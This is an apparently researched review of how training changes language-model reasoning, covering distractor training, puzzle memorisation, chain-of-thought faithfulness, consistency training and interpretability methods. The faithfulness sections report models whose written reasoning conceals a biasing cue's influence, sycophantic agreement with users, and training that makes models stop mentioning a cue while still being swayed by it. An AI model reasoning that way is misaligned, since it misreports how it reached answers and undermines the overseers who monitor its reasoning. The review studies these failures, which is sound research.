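On long problems, the model struggled mainly to follow the chain of dependencies, and distractor training helped little with this. Above 16 steps, nearly every solution with a correct path also had correct arithmetic, so the failures came from missing, extra or wrongly connected quantities. If the model had learned to trace any chain back from the question, it should have improved on longer problems too. The results fit a narrower change, in which the model learned to leave out facts that don't lead to the answer but could still follow only chains of about the length it had practised.

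Unreliability may explain part of this limit. Yang and colleagues had the models propose several options for each next step and used a second model, trained to recognise mistakes, to choose among them. This raised the hard-trained model's accuracy on long distractor problems from 18.6% to 24.2%, so the model could sometimes produce a correct next step even when its single attempt had been wrong.

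Models learned more from problems with the hardest distractors than from a mixture of light, medium and hard ones, and Yang and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than variety. However, the light and medium problems worked poorly by themselves, so the mixture may have done worse simply because it contained fewer hard ones.

In the light-distractor training set, problems with 11 or more steps contain no distractors, yet the model trained on it solved only 7.1% of long distractor-free problems, compared with 17.1% after ordinary training. This loss is hard to attribute to the distractors and may reflect variation between training runs. The researchers don't report that variation, so smaller differences, such as the 5-point lead of hard distractors over the mixture, are uncertain. The 33-point gain in path accuracy is too large to explain this way.

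### What makes longer chains solvable

Small models can learn to follow longer chains than those in their training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on iGSM, the synthetic benchmark from which GSM-DC takes its templates. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. On problems that needed 20, the model got 83.3% of answers right, and 77.0% of its solutions had both a right answer and a valid path. Yang and colleagues' models got about 10% of paths right at 20 steps.

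The amount of varied data probably explains much of the difference. Puduppully and colleagues generated more than 50 million new problems over the course of training, whereas Yang and colleagues repeated 30,000 problems 50 times. Their model also started from one trained on ordinary text, and the two benchmarks use different arithmetic. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests that neither small model size nor distractors alone caused the failure beyond 15 steps.

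Reinforcement learning can also help a model solve longer chains, if the training problems have a suitable length. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning. They counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

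Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the original range, let the model solve more problems with up to 20 operations, even when the versions with and without this training each had 128 tries. On problems within the original range, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single try but not over 128 tries. So the same method can make existing abilities more reliable or extend them, depending on the training problems. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised single-try accuracy by another 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

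Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied chain length and distractors separately. Their stories describe people exchanging objects, and one task is to track an object through a series of events. Making the chain longer adds events involving that object, while making the story more complex adds other chains that may share its people. After initial training on short, simple stories, they gave a 107-million-parameter model the same amount of reinforcement learning in each of three forms:

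| Reinforcement learning covered | Tracking events forward | Working back to a missing event or fact |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chains only | 45.2% | 20.2% |
| More complex stories only | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| Both | 55.9% | 23.5% |

A solution counts toward these scores only if both its path and its answer are correct, and the scores cover all combinations of length and complexity. Training on data that covered both features clearly helped with tracking events forward. This fits the GSM-DC result, where training a model to ignore distractors did little to help it with longer chains, so it needed training on both. But each score comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points in the last column mean little.

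Transfer also depended on the direction of reasoning. When models tracked events forward, their gains on combinations that reinforcement learning had not covered were roughly 50 to 70% of their gains on covered combinations, but when they worked backwards, their performance on uncovered combinations fell on average. The two tasks use the same kind of story and the same rules, so this is evidence against a single general improvement in reasoning.

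### Moving the question

Puduppully and colleagues tested two explanations, besides planning around the question, for why a model might write only the necessary steps. First, they trained a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its solutions left out all unneeded quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal solutions. Models therefore learn from the training solutions whether to leave out unneeded quantities.

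They also kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity. In the iGSM training data, the question always asks for the quantity at the end of the graph, on which nothing else depends. A model could do well by calculating towards that quantity without using the question. In the shop problem without its distractors, such a model would still calculate M if the question asked for Z.

On problems generated with 20 operations, changing which quantity the question asked for raised the share of correct answers with unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. On problems with more irrelevant facts, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities were ones needed for the original question, so the model had partly learned to calculate towards the end of the graph. But more than 90% of its correct solutions still included only the steps the new question needed, which is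 better evidence of a mixed strategy than of a model that ignores the question.

GSM-DC's distractors make the same shortcut harder to use, because a distractor such as S can lie at the end of the graph. But Yang and colleagues did not report a test with moved questions, so we don't know whether training with distractors makes a model depend more on the question.

### Memorised puzzles and better reasoning

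Logic puzzles provide a similar controlled test. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which. Suppose Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that they are the same kind. If Jacob were a knight, his claim would be true and Oliver would be a knight too. But then Oliver would be lying about Jacob, which a knight can't do. So Jacob is a knave, and because his claim is false, Oliver is a knight. If Oliver calls Jacob a knight instead, the answer changes, and both are knights.

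In their 2024 study of memorisation, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on ordinary puzzles of this kind with two to eight people. Each training set usually had 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people. They trained some models on only the answers and others also on worked solutions, which assume a role for one person at a time and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. They used altered puzzles only for testing, so the study measures the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, not data augmentation.

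The models memorised heavily. On the eight-person training puzzles, they scored about 0.5 on LiMem, the memorisation score from the section on altered questions. This means they solved about half of these puzzles in their original form but not when altered.

The models also improved on new puzzles, including puzzles of sizes absent from their training, which they can't have memorised. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. Llama 3 8B, trained on the same kind of data, solved 87% of three-person puzzles.

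Memorisation and reasoning can increase together because LiMem is accuracy multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after they are changed. A model that solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change has a LiMem of 0.16. If it later solves all of them and fails 50% after a change, its LiMem rises to 0.5, although its answers have become more consistent. Xie and colleagues found that LiMem rose during training while models failed a smaller share of the solved puzzles after a change.

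The procedures that the models learned did not always work on easier puzzles. After training on worked solutions to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini did badly on two-person puzzles, the easiest kind. It sometimes kept repeating that an assumption led to no contradiction and never reached an answer. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their models learned shortcuts that solve only some puzzles.

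They also tried to predict which of the training puzzles the model had solved it would still solve after a change to the puzzle. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on features of the text, such as its length, scored up to 0.79 for three-person puzzles. The model therefore probably memorises some puzzles and works out others, and which puzzles it memorises is not purely random.

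### Reversed roles and wrong answers

In the role-flip test, the puzzle states that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The logic is otherwise the same, but the fine-tuned models scored close to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition. Fine-tuning could also have encouraged this, because every training puzzle defined the roles the same way, so the models never needed to read the definition. Varying the definition during training might help, as varying the instructions did in Lin's puzzle experiments.

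The test shows that the models relied on the words' usual meanings. It doesn't show that they failed to reason about the statements, because a model could follow every implication correctly and still give everyone the wrong label.

Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers, which they made by reversing the roles of one or more randomly chosen people in each puzzle. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. They suggest that the model may have learned from the roles that remained correct.

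This explanation is doubtful. If each training answer to a five-person puzzle was equally likely to reverse 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 roles, 60% of the roles in those answers were wrong on average. The most common answer to a given puzzle would reverse all five roles, with a probability of 1/5, compared with 1/25 for each answer that reverses exactly one. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would therefore reverse every role and score zero.

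The results for GPT-4o-mini fit the calculation. When trained only on wrong answers to five-person puzzles, it did not improve and became worse at smaller puzzles. When at most half of the answers were wrong, the fully correct answer was the most common one, and the model improved. The weaker Llama model may have gained partly by learning to give complete answers, because a response counted as correct only if it named every person's role correctly.

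### Reading true and false claims from the network

Xie and colleagues used probes to look for reasoning inside the models trained only on answers. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect information in a network's internal activations. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a puzzle followed by a claim about one person's role, such as "Oliver is a knight." For each layer, they tested how well a probe could separate 200 true claims from 200 false ones.

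After fine-tuning, probe accuracy was nearly perfect around the 14th or 15th layer, whereas before it was usually below 90%. The probes also became accurate at later layers for puzzles with more people. These results would make sense if fine-tuning had taught the model to work out the roles over a series of layers.

But the researchers tested the probes on the same 400 claims they had trained them on. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per layer at each position, enough for a linear classifier to fit even random labels on 400 examples. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence, and the difference between the models before and after fine-tuning is more informative. Even an accurate probe would not show whether the model uses the information to answer (see the section on measurements inside the network).

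### Reinforcement learning on the same puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The model's accuracy rose from 1% to 67% on eight-person puzzles and from 49% to 99% on two-person puzzles, although neither size appeared in training.

The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model itself had written. They tested the trained models on the training puzzles after changing a statement or reordering the statements. Fine-tuning raised LiMem quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new puzzles much more and barely raised LiMem.

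*Logic-RL* summarises this as fine-tuning leading to memorisation and reinforcement learning to generalisation. However, longer solutions could explain part of reinforcement learning's advantage. The fine-tuning data contained only the shortest correct solution to each puzzle, while solutions grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. The 2024 study also found that fine-tuned models improved on puzzles of new sizes, so fine-tuning doesn't only cause memorisation.

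Both studies scored only the final roles, and *Logic-RL* based its reward only on those roles and the format of the response. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes how to turn each statement into a logical constraint that a program can check, so researchers could run a stricter test that examines each deduction as well as the final answer. None of these studies measured the effect of adding altered puzzles to the training data.

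### Small models, fixed templates and written paths

The main training experiment on GSM-DC used a single model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Larger models may learn a more general procedure from the same data, or they may already be able to select the relevant facts and only become more reliable at it. The results show what distractor training can do, but not how often it has the same effect on large models.

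GSM-DC's problems are also written in artificial language, with sentences such as "The number of each Engineering Campus' T&T Supermarket equals 4." A model can trace the dependencies by matching names exactly, but the insurer in the first section would need a model that judges relevance from meaning. The same generator produced the distractors in the training data and the test. Their number and position varied, which rules out some simple shortcuts, but the test included no type of distractor that was held out of training.

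Path accuracy also depends on what the model writes. *DAGGER* points out that an ordinary written solution does not require a model to state whether a quantity is relevant, so a model may leave out the plums without having classified them as irrelevant.

A model can also reach the right answer by an invalid path. Puduppully and colleagues trained their main model only on valid solutions, but the share of its correct answers with an invalid path rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Among the invalid solutions with readable steps, the most common fault was using a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, as in the shop problem. In other cases, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Checking the path catches these errors, but the written steps don't show what the network computed internally.

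The same researchers trained another model to write a solution to an unrelated problem before giving the correct answer. It never wrote a valid path, yet it got 82% of answers right within the trained range, including nearly all problems with up to four operations. A model trained to answer without any written steps got 88% right. A model can therefore reach the answer, at least for short problems, by a computation that does not appear in its written path.

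## Written reasoning as evidence of a changed strategy

Training on altered questions often changes what a model writes, but new written steps are evidence of a new strategy only if they are connected to how the model reaches its answer. Researchers can test this connection in several ways.

### Faithfulness and biasing cues

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test one part of this by adding a cue to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

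In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" for a new question and did not mention the pattern, as Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recount in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Biasing cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026).

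Readers often can't tell from a model's explanation that its answer was biased. When Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 exam questions with biasing cues, 27% of its responses contained a coherent argument for the wrong answer that the cue favoured. The cue's influence can be detected only by comparing the model's answers with and without the cue.

### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

The usual measure counts only cases in which a hint changed the answer. In its version, *CRoS* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly, adds a hint towards a wrong answer, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If a model switches on 40 of 200 questions and acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those, it scores 25%.

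Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, disclose what influenced their answers more often than ordinary models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Another 2025 study found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six types of hint as that study to test 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

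These figures depend on the hint and on how the responses are classified. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 54% of the time, but acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 36% of the time. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Which text a developer reads also matters. Many reasoning models write a long draft before a shorter visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the draft referred to the hint but the visible answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. A draft can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer, so these figures probably overstate how often models admitted the influence.

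Models also disclose a cue less often when it is less direct. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models about disputed questions, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them cues to the user's own views. Some cues were plain summaries, while others were raw material such as emails or browsing history. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

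Among answers that matched the user's view, every model less often wrote that it would tailor the answer when the clue was raw material rather than a summary. The same was true when the clue came from a tool rather than from the user. This matters to the insurer from the first section because a model that handles claims would often receive letters through a tool.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's view by coincidence. Gema and colleagues tested clues for both sides of every question, so an answer that ignored the clue could still match it about half the time. Answers matched the clue between 43% and 58% of the time. If a clue had less influence, more of the matches would be coincidences and fewer answers would mention tailoring, so part of the pattern may reflect weaker influence rather than poorer disclosure.

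### Training a model to reason as if the cue were absent

Bias-augmented consistency training is a form of data augmentation that targets these cues. Chua and colleagues built each training pair in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 answers an ordinary multiple-choice question, with or without written reasoning.
2. A program adds a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that one of the options seems right. It picks the option at random, so the cue is sometimes correct.
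3. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the original response when the model sees the question with the cue.

Half of the 10,000 pairs included written reasoning, and the other half had only an answer. The target was whatever the model had produced without the cue, so nobody had to supply correct answers. A control model was trained on the same kind of responses, but with no cues in the questions.

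The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured it. Where the cue was the order of two options, the table shows how often swapping them changed the model's choice.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
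| Black square beside the right answers in the examples, then beside a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the effect of the held-out cues fell by 37% on average. In the control, the average effect of the held-out cues fell by 12%, so about a third of the held-out improvement could come from fine-tuning in general. The test questions also came from different data sets than the training questions.

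A narrow rule such as "ignore the user's suggestion" can't explain the result for black squares, which involve no suggestion. But the model didn't learn to ignore everything irrelevant. Written arguments still easily misled it, and its answers to ten paraphrases of the same question were no more consistent than before. Variety in the training cues helped, as it did with distractors in reading passages. Training on a single wording of the user's suggestion, instead of many, reduced the average effect of the held-out cues by only 20%.

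Chua and colleagues also trained a model on answers alone. When this model later wrote out its reasoning, the held-out cues still had 30% less effect. Its written arguments changed even though it had not been trained on any, which suggests that the cue affects direct answers and written reasoning by similar means. A developer who sees new arguments after training therefore can't assume that the model learned the arguments themselves.

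The researchers also read 1,040 responses that followed a cue and found that models almost never mentioned it, before or after training. The explanations became more faithful because the cue influenced the answers less, so there was less influence to disclose.

Reinforcement learning with misleading hints also lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake exactly. The model may have learned partly to discount what users write, which is one possible explanation for the gains from this training.

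### When the mention disappears but the influence remains

Consistency training can also make written reasoning less informative. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. Fine-tuning on it therefore penalises a model for writing "the user prefers B", whether or not that preference affects the answer. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to stop mentioning the cue while still being influenced by it.

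Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B to resist arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on difficult exam questions with six kinds of cue. They looked only at questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured. In these cases, both models mentioned the cue much less often after ordinary consistency training, for the trained cue and on average for the held-out ones. Control models trained without cues mentioned them about as often as before.

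Chance complicates this result, because the researchers compared one response with the cue and one without. A model that is guessing may switch answers at random, in which case the cue had no influence for it to report. If training removes most of the cue's real influence, a larger share of the remaining switches will be accidental, and the model could mention the cue less often without concealing anything. That can't easily explain the held-out results for GPT OSS, which on average switched to the favoured answers about as often as before but mentioned the cues less.

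Imran and colleagues propose a form of reinforcement learning that avoids the problem by leaving the wording free. The model answers each question many times with and without the cue, and each response with the cue earns the reward:

*r* = −(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*)

*T* is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 otherwise. *p* is the share of responses that follow the cue when it is present, and *p*₀ is the share that give the same answer when the cue is absent. If *p* is 0.40 and *p*₀ is 0.05, a response that follows the cue scores −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that does not scores +0.14. Mentioning the cue in the reasoning does not change either score.

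This method reduced the influence of held-out cues at least as much as ordinary consistency training, and the models kept mentioning the cues, except that GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. Two training methods can therefore improve resistance to a cue by similar amounts but have very different effects on the written reasoning.

### Matching outputs and matching activations

Consistency training can also act on a model's internal states instead of its words. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared the two approaches on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. One set of models trained on the outputs they had given without the cue, as in the method above. For the other set, training reduced this loss:

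loss = average of ‖*h*(with cue) − *h*₀(without cue)‖²

*h* is the model's internal state at one layer and position, and *h*₀ is the corresponding state of the original model. The average covers the layers and the shared text at the end of both prompts. The table shows the percentage of the time that models avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching internal states |
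|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Training on outputs and training on internal states worked about equally well on the Gemma models, but they changed the network in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs moved the internal states with the cue further from those without it, while training on internal states hardly raised the probability of the target outputs. Distance is a crude measure, since states can move apart in ways that don't affect the answer. Even so, a developer who saw only the sycophancy scores would have had no reason to suspect this difference.

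Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, also found that output matching works through a different internal change than three methods that match internal states. This difference can affect behavior. When they trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after a user repeatedly rejects its answers, output matching nearly eliminated its distressed replies, while the other three methods made them more common.

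### Backtracking as a habit

The most visible change in the writing of reasoning models is backtracking, where a model stops, writes something like "wait", and rechecks or abandons a step. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, tested whether this makes models more robust. They corrupted the written reasoning of two 7-billion-parameter models in three ways, one of which was inserting the word "not" at random places. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model lost substantial accuracy each time. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost much less, and the inserted "not"s hardly affected it.

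The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in R1's solutions to maths and logic problems. The vast majority of it served no purpose, and R1 backtracked even when it was fairly confident in its solution. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model can't detect when a check is necessary, so it has learned to check often.

A habit of checking can be useful even if most of the checks are unnecessary. Suppose a model slips on 20% of problems, and a check corrects three-quarters of slips and never spoils a right answer. If the model checks 10% of its solutions, its accuracy is 80% + 20% × 0.10 × 0.75 = 81.5%. If it checks 90%, its accuracy is 93.5%. Accuracy rises even though four out of five checks are on solutions that were already right, and the model is no better at solving problems or at checking them.

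Whether this counts as a new strategy depends on the level of description. On a single problem, solving and then checking is a different procedure from solving alone. But if the model could already do both before training, then training changed only how often it used each. That would fit the third explanation from the first section, that training makes an existing mechanism more reliable.

There is good evidence that models can usually correct their own reasoning before they are trained to do so. Zhao and colleagues give an example of backtracking by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 671 billion parameters all corrected some of the errors inserted into their reasoning. On competition maths, two non-reasoning models with 70 and 72 billion parameters recovered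 about as well as the reasoning model QwQ 32B Preview.

The distinction affects which mistakes a developer can expect to disappear. Frequent checking should reduce arithmetic slips and misread numbers on many kinds of altered question, but it would do little for a model that always follows the doubling rule. That model would recheck 2 × 6 + 3 + 4 = 19, find the arithmetic correct and leave the plums in the total.

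Models with this habit still miss some mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave reasoning models a wrong first step, presented as their own. Accuracy fell by 3.7% to 11.4% for most of them, but the largest Qwen3 model lost none.

Adding corrupted solutions to the training data may not be enough to teach a model to correct its own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on inserted errors did not produce self-correction, even when the errors covered a wide set of plausible mistakes. Reinforcement learning has worked better, perhaps because the model trains on mistakes and corrections that it produces itself.

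### Editing a written step

A more direct test of written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes too. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had written the reasoning after the fact, as *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) explains. A researcher can get more detail by editing a single step. In the pear problem, this could mean changing "Omar has 9 pears" to "Omar has 10 pears", deleting everything after it and having the model continue. If the model relies on that step, it should answer 16 instead of 15.

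In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran this test on problems each model had already solved. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were wrong after the edit.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

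Gemma almost always recovered on easy maths but often failed on harder tasks. The edits on GSM8K changed numbers or operations, but those on the other benchmarks inserted false claims, so Jia and Mu also ran matched tests. False claims misled Gemma 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, while changed numbers misled it 64.5% of the time on difficult arithmetic. Difficulty therefore mattered more than the type of edit.

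The exact rates are less certain. People who checked a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Other ways of corrupting GSM8K solutions, such as the false equations that Aravindan and Kejriwal used, also do far more damage.

The low rates for the DeepSeek model fit the idea that reasoning models check their steps more. But it is a different model from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training.

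An answer of 15 after the edit is hard to interpret because the model may have corrected the error, worked out Omar's count again from the problem, or never used the written step. Jia and Mu tried to separate explicit corrections from cases in which the model silently ignored the error. The share of recovered continuations classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the AI judge's instructions. Silent recovery also happens without editing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes maths solutions that contain an error, never correct it in writing and still reach the right answer.

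An answer of 16 is more informative because it shows that the written step can determine what follows. It doesn't show that the model relied as much on its original step. A model might compute 15 internally while writing its solution, but follow the text when someone changes it.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing a model's written steps with replacing its internal states. They used chains of made-up facts, where each edit implied a specific new answer. Editing the text of a step changed Qwen3 4B's answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the internal states at the same step, without changing the text, did so in 76.9%. They conclude that editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps. Some of the gap may come from the replacement method, which succeeded only 83% of the time even when applied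 to the underlying fact in the prompt.

The gap was widest on the easiest chains, at 20 points. In the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, replacing internal states worked in 68% of cases on chains of two facts but only 30% on chains of six. The written steps mattered less on harder problems, which is the opposite of what Jia and Mu found, but the tasks differ too much to say why the results disagree.

A cleaner version of the editing test uses tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from the written steps. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), for example, a model marks each item of a rubric and then gives a total. If a researcher changes one mark, the correct total changes by a known amount, so a model that keeps the old total has not used the edited mark. In most maths problems, editing a step does not change the correct answer, because the problem determines it.

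That ambiguity is worst for models trained on corrupted reasoning. After such training, a model should answer 15 more often whatever the edited step contains, as GASP's models did after learning to repair false steps. The model may be checking its written steps more critically or relying on them less, and both strategies produce the same answer.

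## Measurements inside the network

When a model still answers 15 after someone changes Omar's count in its written solution, its internal states may show why. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes in them are called activations. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Researchers can read or overwrite these activations, or switch off components.

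### What a probe can show

Researchers could use a probe, a small trained classifier, to look for Omar's count in a model's activations. They would run the model on thousands of versions of the pear problem, record its activations at one layer, and train the probe to output Omar's count from those activations, such as 9 when Nina has 6 pears and the difference is 3. If the probe also works on new versions, the activations contain enough information to determine Omar's count.

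However, the model may never have computed that count. Suppose it follows the doubling rule, with one activation holding the 6 and another holding the 3. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, so with both weights set to 1 it outputs 9, even though the model never added the two numbers. *Perturbation* (2026) describes this as a general concern about trained analysis tools, which may learn the structure they are supposed to find.

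Even if the model computes the 9, the rest of the network may not use it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the information a probe finds may not affect the model's behavior. This limit also applies to the probes that found true and false claims in models trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may store the information in a form that the probe can't read.

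### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's answer changes.

*Fragile Reasoning* studied why models fail after small changes to the names or number formats in GSM8K problems. The three models it tested solved the original problem but failed the altered one in 29% to 45% of 677 pairs. For 60 of these failures per model, the researchers used patching, which meant copying activations from the run on the original problem into the run on the altered one, one layer at a time. They also tried to repair the failures, either by fine-tuning only the layers that seemed responsible or by steering, which meant adding the average difference between the two runs' activations.

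| Model | Failures corrected by patching | Failures corrected by fine-tuning chosen layers | Failures corrected by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 60 | 25 of 222 | 27 of 222 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 60 | 15 of 305 | 16 of 305 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 | 14 of 195 |

The researchers conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow pathway, while those of the other models are spread across the network. But although patching corrected 72% of Llama's failures, fine-tuning the layers they had identified corrected only 11%. This may be because activations from the original run can contain part of the right answer, so a patch can correct a failure without affecting its cause.

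Trying many layers can also make a result look stronger than it is. The researchers switched off the attention heads in one layer at a time and counted a success if this corrected the answer at any layer. This worked for 27 of Mistral's 60 failures, but on average only about one of its 32 layers worked per problem. If an answer is close to the borderline between wrong and right, one of 32 such changes may well correct it by chance.

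Researchers can also replace all of a model's reasoning on one question with its reasoning on another. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3 scored 70.7% on ordinary questions and 32.3% on adversarial versions. When it was given an adversarial question with its reasoning from the ordinary version, it scored 70.3%, so the alterations lowered accuracy almost entirely through the written reasoning. CODI, which reasons in internal vectors instead of words, fell from 56.0% to 2.7%, and the reasoning from the ordinary question raised its accuracy to only 25.7%. The alterations must therefore also have affected CODI's answers by another route.

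A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out a task. To find one, researchers patch many connections and keep those with the largest effect on the answer. They then replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, for example with average values, and measure what share of the model's performance remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness. High faithfulness shows that the circuit is enough to do the task on the inputs tested, but researchers need further experiments to find out what each part computes.

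### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a form of patching that tests a specific hypothesis about the steps a model follows. Suppose researchers believe a certain activation holds Omar's count. They run the model on the original problem, in which Nina has 6 pears, and on a version in which she has 7 and the difference is 4, so Omar has 11. They then copy the activation from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 6 + 11 = 17, which is not the correct answer to either problem.

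Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network has two hidden values:

- *h*₁ = 0.45*x* + 0.05*y*
- *h*₂ = 0.05*x* + 0.5*y*

It outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is greater than zero.

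| *x* | *y* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

All four outputs are correct. We can test the hypothesis that *h*₁ represents *x* and *h*₂ represents *y* by combining *h*₁ from the input (1, 0) with *h*₂ from the input (0, 1). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be "true", because *x* is true in the first input and *y* is true in the second. But 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false".

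Each of the two hidden values has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. For each hidden value, four swaps should give "true", but only the swap of (1, 1) with itself does. Of the other three, one gives −0.05 and two give exactly 0, which counts as false. The network therefore fails 6 of the 32 swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32 = 81.25%.

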